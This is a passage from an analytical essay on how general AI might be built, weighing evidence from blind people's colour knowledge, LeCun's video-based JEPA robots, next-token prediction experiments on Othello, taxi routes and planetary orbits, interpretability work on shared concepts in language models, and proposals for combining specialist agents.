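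None of these tests measures what a model can do with its knowledge. A model might underestimate how strongly people associate lemons with the mouth and still correctly predict that lemon juice stings in a cut.

### People blind from birth

People who have never seen colour provide a good test of what language can convey, because nobody can touch, smell or taste a colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about causes and effects involving colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites studies in which people blind from birth had knowledge much like that of sighted people, even about objects and events that people usually learn about by sight.

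Blind people's ideas about colour differ somewhat from sighted people's. Sighted people tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age made the same association, but less strongly. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree more about natural things such as bananas, and about objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about other manufactured objects. One would expect roughly this pattern if blind people learn about colour from conversation, since people have more reason to mention the colour of a stop sign than of a stapler.

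The evidence shows that someone can build a useful model of colour without any sensory data about colour, but not that a mind could do without sensory data altogether. A blind child still hears, touches and moves, and so has plenty of grounded words to learn the rest from, as Harnad's account requires.

Knowing about colour is also different from recognising it. A person blind from birth may know that a red shirt clashes with orange trousers, but be unable to tell which shirt is red. A phone that reads out colours would solve this problem without giving the person any visual experience. Similarly, an AI system that learned mainly from text might need a camera to apply its model to the scene in front of it, even if it didn't need one to build the model.

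### Four years of a child's vision

Yann LeCun argued in a speech that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence because there is too little text. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that the public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the amount of visual information a child receives in four years.

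The figure of 10^14 bytes in four years is plausible. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day spends about 17,500 hours, or 63 million seconds, awake in that time, so the figure works out to about 1.6 million bytes per second. The two optic nerves have roughly a million fibres each, so each fibre would have to carry a little less than one byte per second.

However, these numbers don't show that text provides too little data. If the number of bytes were what mattered, a model trained on all public text would have had as much to learn from as a four-year-old. Video is far more abundant than text, though. LeCun pointed out that people upload the same amount, 10^14 bytes, to YouTube in about half an hour.

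Bytes of video and text also don't carry equal amounts of useful information. At 1.6 million bytes per second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives nearly 6 billion bytes, about as many as 10,000 novels contain. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas writers usually try not to repeat the previous sentence. A person reading English at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 400,000 years to read 10^14 bytes.

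A child blind from birth receives none of the visual data LeCun counts and still grows up to be generally intelligent. Such a child has other senses, so this doesn't refute premise 4, but it shows that general intelligence doesn't depend on visual data. LeCun's argument would be stronger if it were about the content of that data rather than the amount. Video shows how cloth folds and milk spills in more detail than anyone would bother to describe.

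### How a system learns from video

LeCun's alternative to text prediction is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied it to video and then to robots in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta project in which LeCun took part.

In the first stage, a network called the encoder turns video into lists of numbers, known as representations. The training program hides parts of each clip, and a second network, the predictor, uses what remains to predict the representation of the hidden parts. A system that predicted pixels would have to predict the position of every blade of grass in a field. Predicting representations lets V-JEPA 2 leave out such details and focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

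An encoder could make every prediction correct by giving the same output for every clip, but the predictions would then be useless. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues took the correct answers from a separate copy of the encoder, which changes only slowly as a running average of the original.

The training data contained more than a million hours of internet video, nearly 60 times as many as a four-year-old has been awake. After this stage of training, the system could fill in missing parts of a video, but it could not predict what a particular action would do.

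Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control, along with a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned to forecast the representation of the next frame from the current frame and a movement of the arm. The researchers didn't provide labels for what task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded.

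A person gives the system a picture of the goal, and the system searches for an action whose predicted result is close to the goal's representation. Suppose a representation had only two numbers and the goal was (5, 2). If the system predicts that one action will lead to (3, 2) and another to (1, 4), their distances from the goal are 2 + 0 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6, so it chooses the first. In practice, V-JEPA 2 compares 800 candidates, samples new ones similar to the best, and repeats this for ten rounds. It carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again.

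Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials, so small differences mean little.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
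| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

They also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place an object.

V-JEPA 2 needed some help from the researchers. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

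The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn much of what it needs for simple physical tasks by watching. The system also needed data about actions, though surprisingly little. But V-JEPA 2 learned from recordings of an arm that people controlled, and its weights didn't change while it planned. The experiment therefore supports the view that a system needs sensory data and examples of actions with their consequences, but not that it must act for itself or have a body during training.

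### Robots and cats

In the same speech, LeCun also argued from the limits of current machines, saying that no robot can match a cat, even in basic physical understanding and control. Transformer similarly observes that language models have absorbed the books about driving but can't drive a car.

Recent results support his view of the state of robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger predictor, with 8 billion weights, on data from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours of video with matching records of actions. On a real robot arm, given only a picture of the final goal, the system succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. π0.5, a rival model that follows written instructions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts at the same tasks. Neither system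 comes close to a cat's abilities, though the comparison between the two is only rough because they had different training and received their goals in different forms.

Larger models did better, and simple abilities appeared with less training than complex ones. In simulation, models learned first to move the arm and then to avoid an obstacle. Learning to push an object towards a target took much more computation. However, Zholus and colleagues estimate that RoboJEPA's prediction error is already close to the lowest level it can reach with its current data and training budget.

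Planning further ahead remains difficult. *LeWAM* (2026) tested two JEPA planners on the Push-T task. As the goal moved from 25 steps away to 100, the better planner's success rate fell from about 95% to 43%, and the other's from 69% to 3%. Small errors accumulate when a system bases new predictions on its earlier ones. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, long goals are the ones that require an accurate world model.

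How a model organises its information may matter as much as the amount of video it was trained on. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a system that represented scenes as separate objects succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm planning tests, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. This result fits Thórisson's view that models should have identifiable parts.

The comparison with cats is therefore weaker evidence for premise 4 than it first appears. If robots lacked only sensory data, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video, should handle a box better than it does. The problem could be the learning method, the hardware or a lack of practice. Cats also inherit much of their skill, and they are not generally intelligent in the sense at issue. They move well without language, but that doesn't show whether a system needs physical skill to reason about law or mathematics.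 LeCun himself accepts that language models are strong in these fields.

LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to pursue these ideas, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result in its own name at the time. That September, Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, who had also worked on V-JEPA 2, said that it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives May 2028 as the median date for the company's first public release, and a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

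### Watching and acting

There is a separate argument that action is required. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing shows which things tend to occur together, for example that people who take aspirin often have headaches. Doing shows what happens if someone takes an aspirin. Imagining concerns whether a headache that went away would have done so without the aspirin. A learner that only watches can easily get stuck at the level of seeing, like the system that observes a beep and a flash together and never mutes the beep.

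A theorem by David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero shows how much the choice of actions can matter. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA, a relative of V-JEPA 2, will recover the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed. One condition is that the data cover the possible situations fairly evenly.

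They tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints and measured how well the system recovered the joint angles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the arm's positions covered the whole range evenly, the score was about 0.95. When the arm was pursuing a goal, and so kept returning to similar positions, the score never rose above 0.5.

A learner doesn't have to act for itself. The learner in this experiment could have used the movements of anyone's arm, as long as they were varied. V-JEPA 2 also learned the effects of actions from other people's recordings, and text can supply the same kind of knowledge. Someone who reads a report of a drug trial learns, without treating anyone, what happened when doctors gave the drug to some patients and withheld it from others.

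Acting lets a learner choose the experiment it needs. A mechanic with a good manual can repair many engines using what other people have discovered. But when an engine has a fault that nobody has recorded, someone has to disconnect a part and see what changes. A system without a body could ask a person to do this and describe the result, as long as it knew which part to ask about.

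## One large predictor trained on human data

The most influential alternative to cumulative modelling is to train one very large network to predict text, images and other human data. A system without senses or a body can still learn about the world from such records. Proponents favour this approach because they think a network can predict such varied material well only by learning what produced it. In this proposal, a single system becomes general, and it develops only during training.

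### Why prediction might produce a world model

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave a well-known statement of the idea in an interview with Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so in his view a network that predicts it well enough must have learned a good deal about those causes.

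Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose the training text includes sums of two three-digit numbers. Memorising every such sum would take 900 × 900 = 810,000 facts, while adding column by column takes only 200, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A network that learns the column method has room left for other things, and it also gets sums right that never appeared in training.

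Sutskever extends this to everything people write about. If learning causes is the most efficient way to predict text, a network trained on cookery, chess and contract law will learn how all three work, and training on more subjects will give it a wider range of skills.

Sutskever also thinks a network trained to imitate people could surpass them, contrary to the common view. A user could ask the network what someone with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, he thinks the network could extrapolate from ordinary people, though only up to a point.

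The argument gives good reason to think that a model of the causes would help with prediction, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and a network might reach a very low error with thousands of approximate rules that each cover some of the sums. Sutskever's point about surpassing people depends on whether the network learns a model of the causes or a collection of approximate rules, because such rules tend to fail on cases unlike those in the training data.

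Sutskever was more cautious than the argument suggests. He told Patel that the current approach would go very far, but that AGI "quite likely" would not take exactly that form. He went further in a second interview in November 2025, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever now runs a company called SSI, and one chapter of the recording is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment". The best-known advocate of prediction therefore no longer seems to be counting on a predictor that stops learning on release. However, Transformer points out that there is still little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop working.

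### The claim that it has already worked

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an invited comment in *Nature*, answers yes. Johnson, writing for the University of California, says it grew out of a year of discussion among four academics in San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* opens with the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. The comment says the answer to Turing's question of whether a machine could do this now looks like "yes". It concludes that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", a line quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* It argues that people resist this conclusion because they are confused about what general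 intelligence is, compare machines with people unfairly, or assume that intelligence has to look human.

The demand for fair comparison is reasonable. A language model shouldn't have to be good at everything, since nobody expects that of one person. The definitions of Legg and Hutter and of Morris and colleagues are also based on what a system does, regardless of what is inside it.

But conversation is evidence of skill, so Chollet's objection still applies that a machine's skill, unlike a person's, may reflect little more than its training data. A language model that solves a hard physics problem may have trained on thousands of similar ones.

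If Chen and colleagues are right, that counts against premise 3, because the weights of the systems they mean don't change during use. A proponent of premise 3 can reply that Chen and colleagues set the standard too low. An AGI, as defined at the start, must be able to *acquire* competence as widely as a person can, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of AGI, and further demonstrations of skill won't settle it.

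Conversation is also a poor test of whether a system has one coherent model of the world. Someone who has memorised the usual answers about tides can sound convincing without knowing what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. Researchers have trained networks on small worlds whose rules they know exactly to find out what a network learns from prediction.

### A board inside a network

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. The training data consisted of lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", and included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts.

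Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. Their best probes got only about 1.7% of squares wrong.

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. The researchers therefore altered the network's internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite colour, and checked which moves the network now predicted. Its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

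This is strong evidence that Sutskever's idea holds in a small world. The network wasn't explicitly trained to track the board, but doing so helped it predict moves, and it learned a representation of the board that it used in its predictions. However, Othello has few rules and no hidden information, and 20 million games cover it far more thoroughly than any text covers ordinary life.

### Directions without a map

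Two years later, Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the streets of New York. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys, then asked for directions between pairs of places. The networks nearly always gave a valid route, which suggests they had learned a map.

Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks to take detours. A person with a map can find another route after a wrong turn. When one of the networks had to take an unplanned turn about 1% of the time, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the network's directions and found streets that don't exist, some passing over other streets.

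In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, an article on world models from the Chinese site Huxiu, 蒋 (2026) attributes the failure to the kind of data, saying the system had only written descriptions of journeys and lacked the mental map that lets people imagine alternatives. But the Othello network also had only written descriptions, and it still formed something like an internal board.

The variety of the data may explain more. Taxi drivers mostly take sensible routes, so the training directions rarely showed how to get back from a bad position. Networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on random routes through the same streets handled detours much better. This supports the claim that breadth of data matters, but it also shows that a network trained on a lot of data about one kind of behaviour can still have a poor model of the place where it happens.

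### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing the cause. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also governs falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could match Kepler's predictions would also learn Newtonian gravity.

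They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the planets' positions into sequences of tokens. A network with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. It did this extremely well, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet would stay where it was.

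In principle, such predictions contain information about the force. The straight-line rule for the ball in Pong was that the next position equals twice the current one minus the previous one. A planet departs from this rule because gravity pulls it, and over short intervals the departure is nearly proportional to the force on the planet divided by its mass. Someone who knows some physics could work out the direction of the force from three accurate positions.

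The researchers tested whether the network could use this information. They trained it further on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, then had it predict the force at the remaining points. The predicted forces were badly wrong in both size and direction.

Next, they trained it on forces in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

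m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the best fit was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 × m₁, which does not mention distance at all. When the researchers gave a much simpler learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

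Part of this comparison is unfair because the mass of a light planet has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have learned the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two known forces from each test system. They repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, and the resulting law was again wrong.

The problem also doesn't explain the failure on our own solar system. In that test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which meant the planet's mass no longer mattered. The network still incorrectly predicted how the force changed along the orbit.

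The experiment shows that a system can contain predictive information without being able to reuse it. Richens and colleagues proved that someone could extract a model from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent. The orbit network made very accurate predictions, but they didn't readily transfer to a closely related question.

### Rules of thumb

One explanation for these results is that networks trained to predict hold many local rules of thumb, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics", instead of one unified model. In Othello, one rule might be that a square is empty if nobody has played there yet. Another might be that two particular discs flip whenever a certain move follows a certain pattern. Enough of these rules can reproduce the board in almost any game, although none of them describes how Othello works in general.

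Vafa and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found collections of this kind inside networks. One examined a network that played Othello. The other found that a network solved arithmetic problems with a patchwork of methods, even though learning one general method would have been efficient. This finding weakens the example of the three-digit sums.

Vafa and colleagues trained one of their own Othello networks to write out the whole board, and it often got squares wrong. But the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had learned to tell boards apart mainly where the difference affected the next move. We would expect this from Nayebi's results, since no goal the network had trained on depended on the other differences.

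In another test, they gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on 100 labelled games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents games by their boards should give those sequences the same label. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An otherwise identical network that had never trained on Othello moves scored 0.71.

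Other results in the same paper are more favourable. The transformer that had learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more discs on the board 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that had not. It also did better on two other questions about the board. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught it something it could reuse on other tasks, though this fell well short of a complete model of the game.

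Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has offered the rules-of-thumb interpretation for language models in general. 蒋 reports her observation that these models often make mistakes about space and physical situations, for example when a user uploads a map and asks questions about it. Reliance on rules of thumb would explain why a model can discuss geography fluently but misread a map. But people misread maps too, and a few mistakes are compatible with a world model that is unified but inaccurate.

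People may not have a single world model either. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told the same publication that it is a serious misunderstanding of the human mind to think they do. He says people switch between many models depending on the situation and the task. Someone may use one set of ideas to catch a ball and another to solve a mechanics problem, and the two can conflict.

Generality depends on whether a system can apply what it knows to a new task, and whether changing one fact updates everything that follows from it. Memorised routes are hard to correct when a street closes, just as the printed table of actions was hard to correct after somebody oiled the sticky door.

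### Shared concepts in a large language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried something like this test on much larger networks. They look for internal representations of concepts that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives, for each word, a pattern of activity that generally disposes the model to say it.

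The researchers can use these patterns to read which concepts are active and replace one with another. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

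They repeated this on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The replacement produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Replacing the intermediate concept worked at an earlier stage of processing than replacing the answer. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number, and that the replacement didn't work just because the pattern for "ant" contained some of the pattern for "6".

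Another experiment tests the rules-of-thumb explanation more directly. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of France with that of China as it answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. They made exactly the same replacement each time, and all three answers changed to match China. If the model had separate rules for capitals and languages, each with its own way of representing France, a single replacement would be unlikely to change both answers.

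Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised the total to 101. The replacement worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

These results are good evidence that large models share some representations between tasks, but they don't show that a model's knowledge of France is unified. The replacement changes which country the model is processing at that moment and leaves what it has learned about France in the weights. The results therefore don't show whether correcting one stored fact would also correct everything that follows from it.

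Other parts of the study fit the rules-of-thumb reading better. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model was using the fact that the passage was in Spanish in at least two ways, and the replacement changed one without affecting the other.

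The shared patterns also never account for more than 10% of the variation in the network's internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these patterns to planning a shopping trip and the rest of the activity to adjusting one's posture. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest shared patterns throughout much of the network, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

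A large language model seems to have many specialised routines and a smaller set of concepts that different routines can use. This mixture suggests that the choice between one unified model and a collection of heuristics is too simple. It doesn't count against the model's generality, because a human mind may have a similar division between deliberate thought and well-practised habits.

The study's lens shows which concepts are active but not how the model relates them. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents the spider as *having* eight legs. Predicting the effects of an action requires such relations, so a list of active concepts does not amount to a world model. Gurnee and colleagues expect models to have more relational structure than the lens can detect.

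### What scale might change

The experiments with known worlds used small networks. The orbit network had 109 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the largest language models, and the Othello networks were about as small. Their results, whether encouraging or not, show what prediction can produce, but not what a model trained on most of the internet has learned.

Vafa and colleagues tried a simplified version of the orbit test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. They couldn't run the full test because they had no access to the weights and each model would have needed a great deal of extra training. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces, and asked for the values at the remaining positions.

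The problem is easy for someone who recognises it. With the sun at the origin and both masses fixed, the force times the square of the distance is constant. In the published example, the force is 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance there is 728.3, so the constant is about 0.0212. At (−20.28, −15.66) the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 0.0000323.

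The training data for all three language models certainly covered Newton's law, but most of their predictions were poor. The formulas that fitted their answers were simpler than those of the small orbit network, but still wrong. This result is more worrying for Sutskever's argument than the small network's failure, because the language models only had to identify as relevant a law they could already reproduce, whereas the small network had to infer the law.

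The trial was small, however, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models also had to write out hundreds of numbers, so arithmetic mistakes or a failure to carry through a long calculation could be mistaken for a poor grasp of physics. A better trial would let the models use a calculator or write a program, as a physicist would.

There is reason to expect larger networks and more varied data to help a predictor form a shared model instead of a patchwork of rules. A rule of thumb that works for taxi routes fails on random routes, so adding random routes to the data forces the network to find something better. Each new kind of data adds cases that a shared model can handle but a patchwork can't. Gurnee and colleagues' replacements worked better in Sonnet than in the smaller Haiku, which fits this expectation. But they worked no better in Opus than in Sonnet, and the study leaves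 open how shared concepts develop as models get larger.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A bigger network can hold more rules of thumb, so it has less need to replace them with a general method. The orbit network also shows that a model can predict almost perfectly with little understanding of causes. Once the error is close to zero, further training on the same kind of data is unlikely to reorganise what the network has learned.

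Scale therefore probably helps most when it brings in new kinds of problem, and less when it adds only weights or more examples of familiar problems. If so, how much understanding a larger predictor gains would depend on how well human data cover the situations it will meet. Unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, test this better than questions that resemble the training data.

### Cumulative modelling, done once

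The results of Gurnee and colleagues suggest that training unifies some of the regularities it extracts, which would make it more like cumulative modelling. The resemblance ends when the developers freeze the weights. This route therefore does build up a model of the world over time, but only once, before anyone uses the system.

The training data also contain models of the world that people built up over time. Generations of people observed the planets, argued about them and corrected one another's mistakes before anyone could write down Newton's law. A network trained on their books gets the law without repeating that work. This is a great advantage over the orbit network, which started with only the planets' positions. It also explains how a predictor can contain so much knowledge without having investigated anything.

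Training on human data also makes the predictor dependent on what people have already found out. Sutskever's imaginary person of great insight would have to reach conclusions that are not in the data, and the orbit experiment gives no evidence that accurate prediction is enough for that. The system would need some way to test its ideas and learn from the results.

Developers have already moved in this direction. In his first interview with Patel, Sutskever already said that AI systems were generating most of the data for reinforcement learning, while people mainly trained the part that assigned rewards. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 is a clear example outside language. According to 蒋, it learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recordings of human players, then improved its own play by trying actions inside this learned model. It learned to mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands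 of actions, in a new game world each time. Dreamer 4 plays only one game, but it shows that a system can use human data to build a model and then learn from its own attempts, all before release.

If such training covered nearly everything a general agent would have to do, the system might need to learn very little in use, and premise 3 would fail in practice. Chen and colleagues think current systems already meet a reasonable standard of general intelligence. But the detour and orbit experiments show that a predictor can look competent until a task requires it to use what it has learned in a new way, and the small trial on language models suggests that larger models still had this problem in 2025. A single predictor remains a serious candidate for general intelligence, but its success would show that most of the modelling can happen during training, not that a general system can do without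 modelling.

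## Combining narrow systems, or using them to build a successor

A large predictor has to learn every skill itself. In two other proposals, each system stays narrow, but engineers might combine many of them into a general system or use them to design and train a general successor.

### Minds and markets built from specialists

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a mind of this kind in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. Such a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent named Builder switches on three others. One chooses a place to start, one adds blocks, and one detects when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Builder only switches on the right agents in the right order, and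 contains no information about seeing or grasping.

Minsky also explained how such a society could learn. When a group of agents solves a problem, a structure he called a K-line records which agents were active, so the mind can reactivate the same group for a similar problem later. The society thus builds up a record of how to use its agents, while the agents themselves stay simple.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to software in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects AI to develop as "comprehensive AI services", each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. No service would have every skill, but customers could find one for almost any task. For tasks nobody foresaw, there would be a service that develops new services. Drexler also argues that a translation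 service, for example, can be competent without learning on the job, as long as its developers, human or automated, learn from its failures and release a better version.

A network of agents might become general without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility "patchwork AGI". The agents would pass each task to the one with the best skills or tools, and break up tasks that none could do alone. In their example, an orchestrator has to produce a financial report. It assigns one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and another to analyse the trends by writing and running code. It then combines the results into a report that no single agent could have produced.

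Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think there are economic reasons to expect this arrangement. A leading model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and then need software to direct work among them. Common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use one another. General ability could build up slowly as the network gains skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for directing the work. Because there may be no clear moment when it arrives, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects.

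The network they describe doesn't exist yet. Its agents would be "sub-AGI" but not necessarily narrow, since some could be copies of one broadly skilled language model with different tools and instructions. Even if a patchwork of such agents became general, that wouldn't show that a collection of chess engines and recipe planners could.

### A bakery in an unfamiliar town

Imagine that an owner asks an orchestrator to open a bakery in a town that none of its specialists has dealt with before. Six of them send back reports:

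| Specialist | Report | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Property finder | A cheap shop is available in a lane near the river | Almost everything |
| Lease reader | No vehicles can enter the lane before 9 a.m. | Flour deliveries |
| Flour buyer | The cheapest mill delivers at 5 a.m. | Access to the lane |
| Equipment buyer | The best oven needs an industrial power supply | The shop's wiring |
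| Sales forecaster | About 900 people walk past each morning, judging by last year's counts | The budget and the choice of shop |
| News reader | The town will close its footbridge for repairs from April to October | The sales forecast |

Every report is correct, but the plan could still fail. The flour would arrive four hours before a van could reach the shop, and the oven might not run. If most of the 900 people come across the footbridge, the bakery would lose them for seven months.

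A programmer who has seen a few shops open could foresee the problems with the oven and the flour, and have the software compare the oven's requirements with the shop's wiring, and delivery times with the hours of access. The bridge closure is harder to catch because something has to connect it with last year's count, and the forecaster doesn't need information about how people reach the lane to do its job. The news reader has hundreds of other items about the town, and without some idea of where the customers come from, the system has no more reason to link the closed bridge to bread sales than it has to link an item about a new mayor.

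More connections of this kind appear after the bakery opens. The accounts show that sales drop every Thursday, and the news reader has an item about a Thursday market in the next town, but only the two facts together explain the drop. Once the system has connected them, it should order less flour for Thursdays, change the staff's hours, and check market days before choosing a site for a second shop. A system that only passes messages between specialists would have to discover the effect again at the second shop.

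### Whether the parts would fit together

A survey of learning methods by Thórisson and colleagues helps explain their doubts about joining incompatible mechanisms. Multitask learning, in which a system learns several tasks at once, requires the number of tasks to be known in advance and assumes that they all use the same form of input. Other methods take tasks one after another, but typically rely on a signal that a new task has begun, which a cumulative learner doesn't get. A cumulative learner built from these methods would therefore lack information they depend on.

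Peter Voss, the founder of Aigo.ai, argues in Towards Data Science's *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI* that narrow systems use such varied architectures and forms of data that combining them is typically impossible, let alone getting them to support one another. He also says developers can't simply add what the designs lack, such as long-term memory or the ability to learn from a single example.

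The engineering would be hard even without any conflict of theory. Clune (2019) points out in *AI-GAs* that a component can work well with some components and badly with others, and that it is hard to tell which part of a complex machine needs fixing. The successful projects he mentions combined roughly six to thirteen components, but he thinks general intelligence may need dozens or hundreds. With 30 components and three versions of each, engineers would have 3^30 (about 206 trillion) combinations to choose from before deciding how to connect them.

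The bakery avoids most of these problems because its specialists only exchange finished results. The lease reader could be a hand-written logic program and the forecaster a neural network, since they don't need to work the same way. Language models make the exchange easier because they can turn many kinds of results into text and back.

Even when the parts fit together perfectly, though, exchanging only results can leave out information that the task requires. The figure of 900, for example, omits the street-by-street data behind it, which might have shown how many people came over the bridge. The forecaster's designers decided what it would report before anyone knew that the bridge would matter.

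### Any fact may bear on any other

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained why this problem is so general. He thought perception works through modules, each of which uses only its own kind of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so what the viewer knows doesn't reach the part of the mind that judges the lengths.

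Fodor argued that forming beliefs can't work like this, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. In science, a fact about plants could help settle a question about the stars if someone found the connection. A module that considers only certain kinds of fact will miss such connections.

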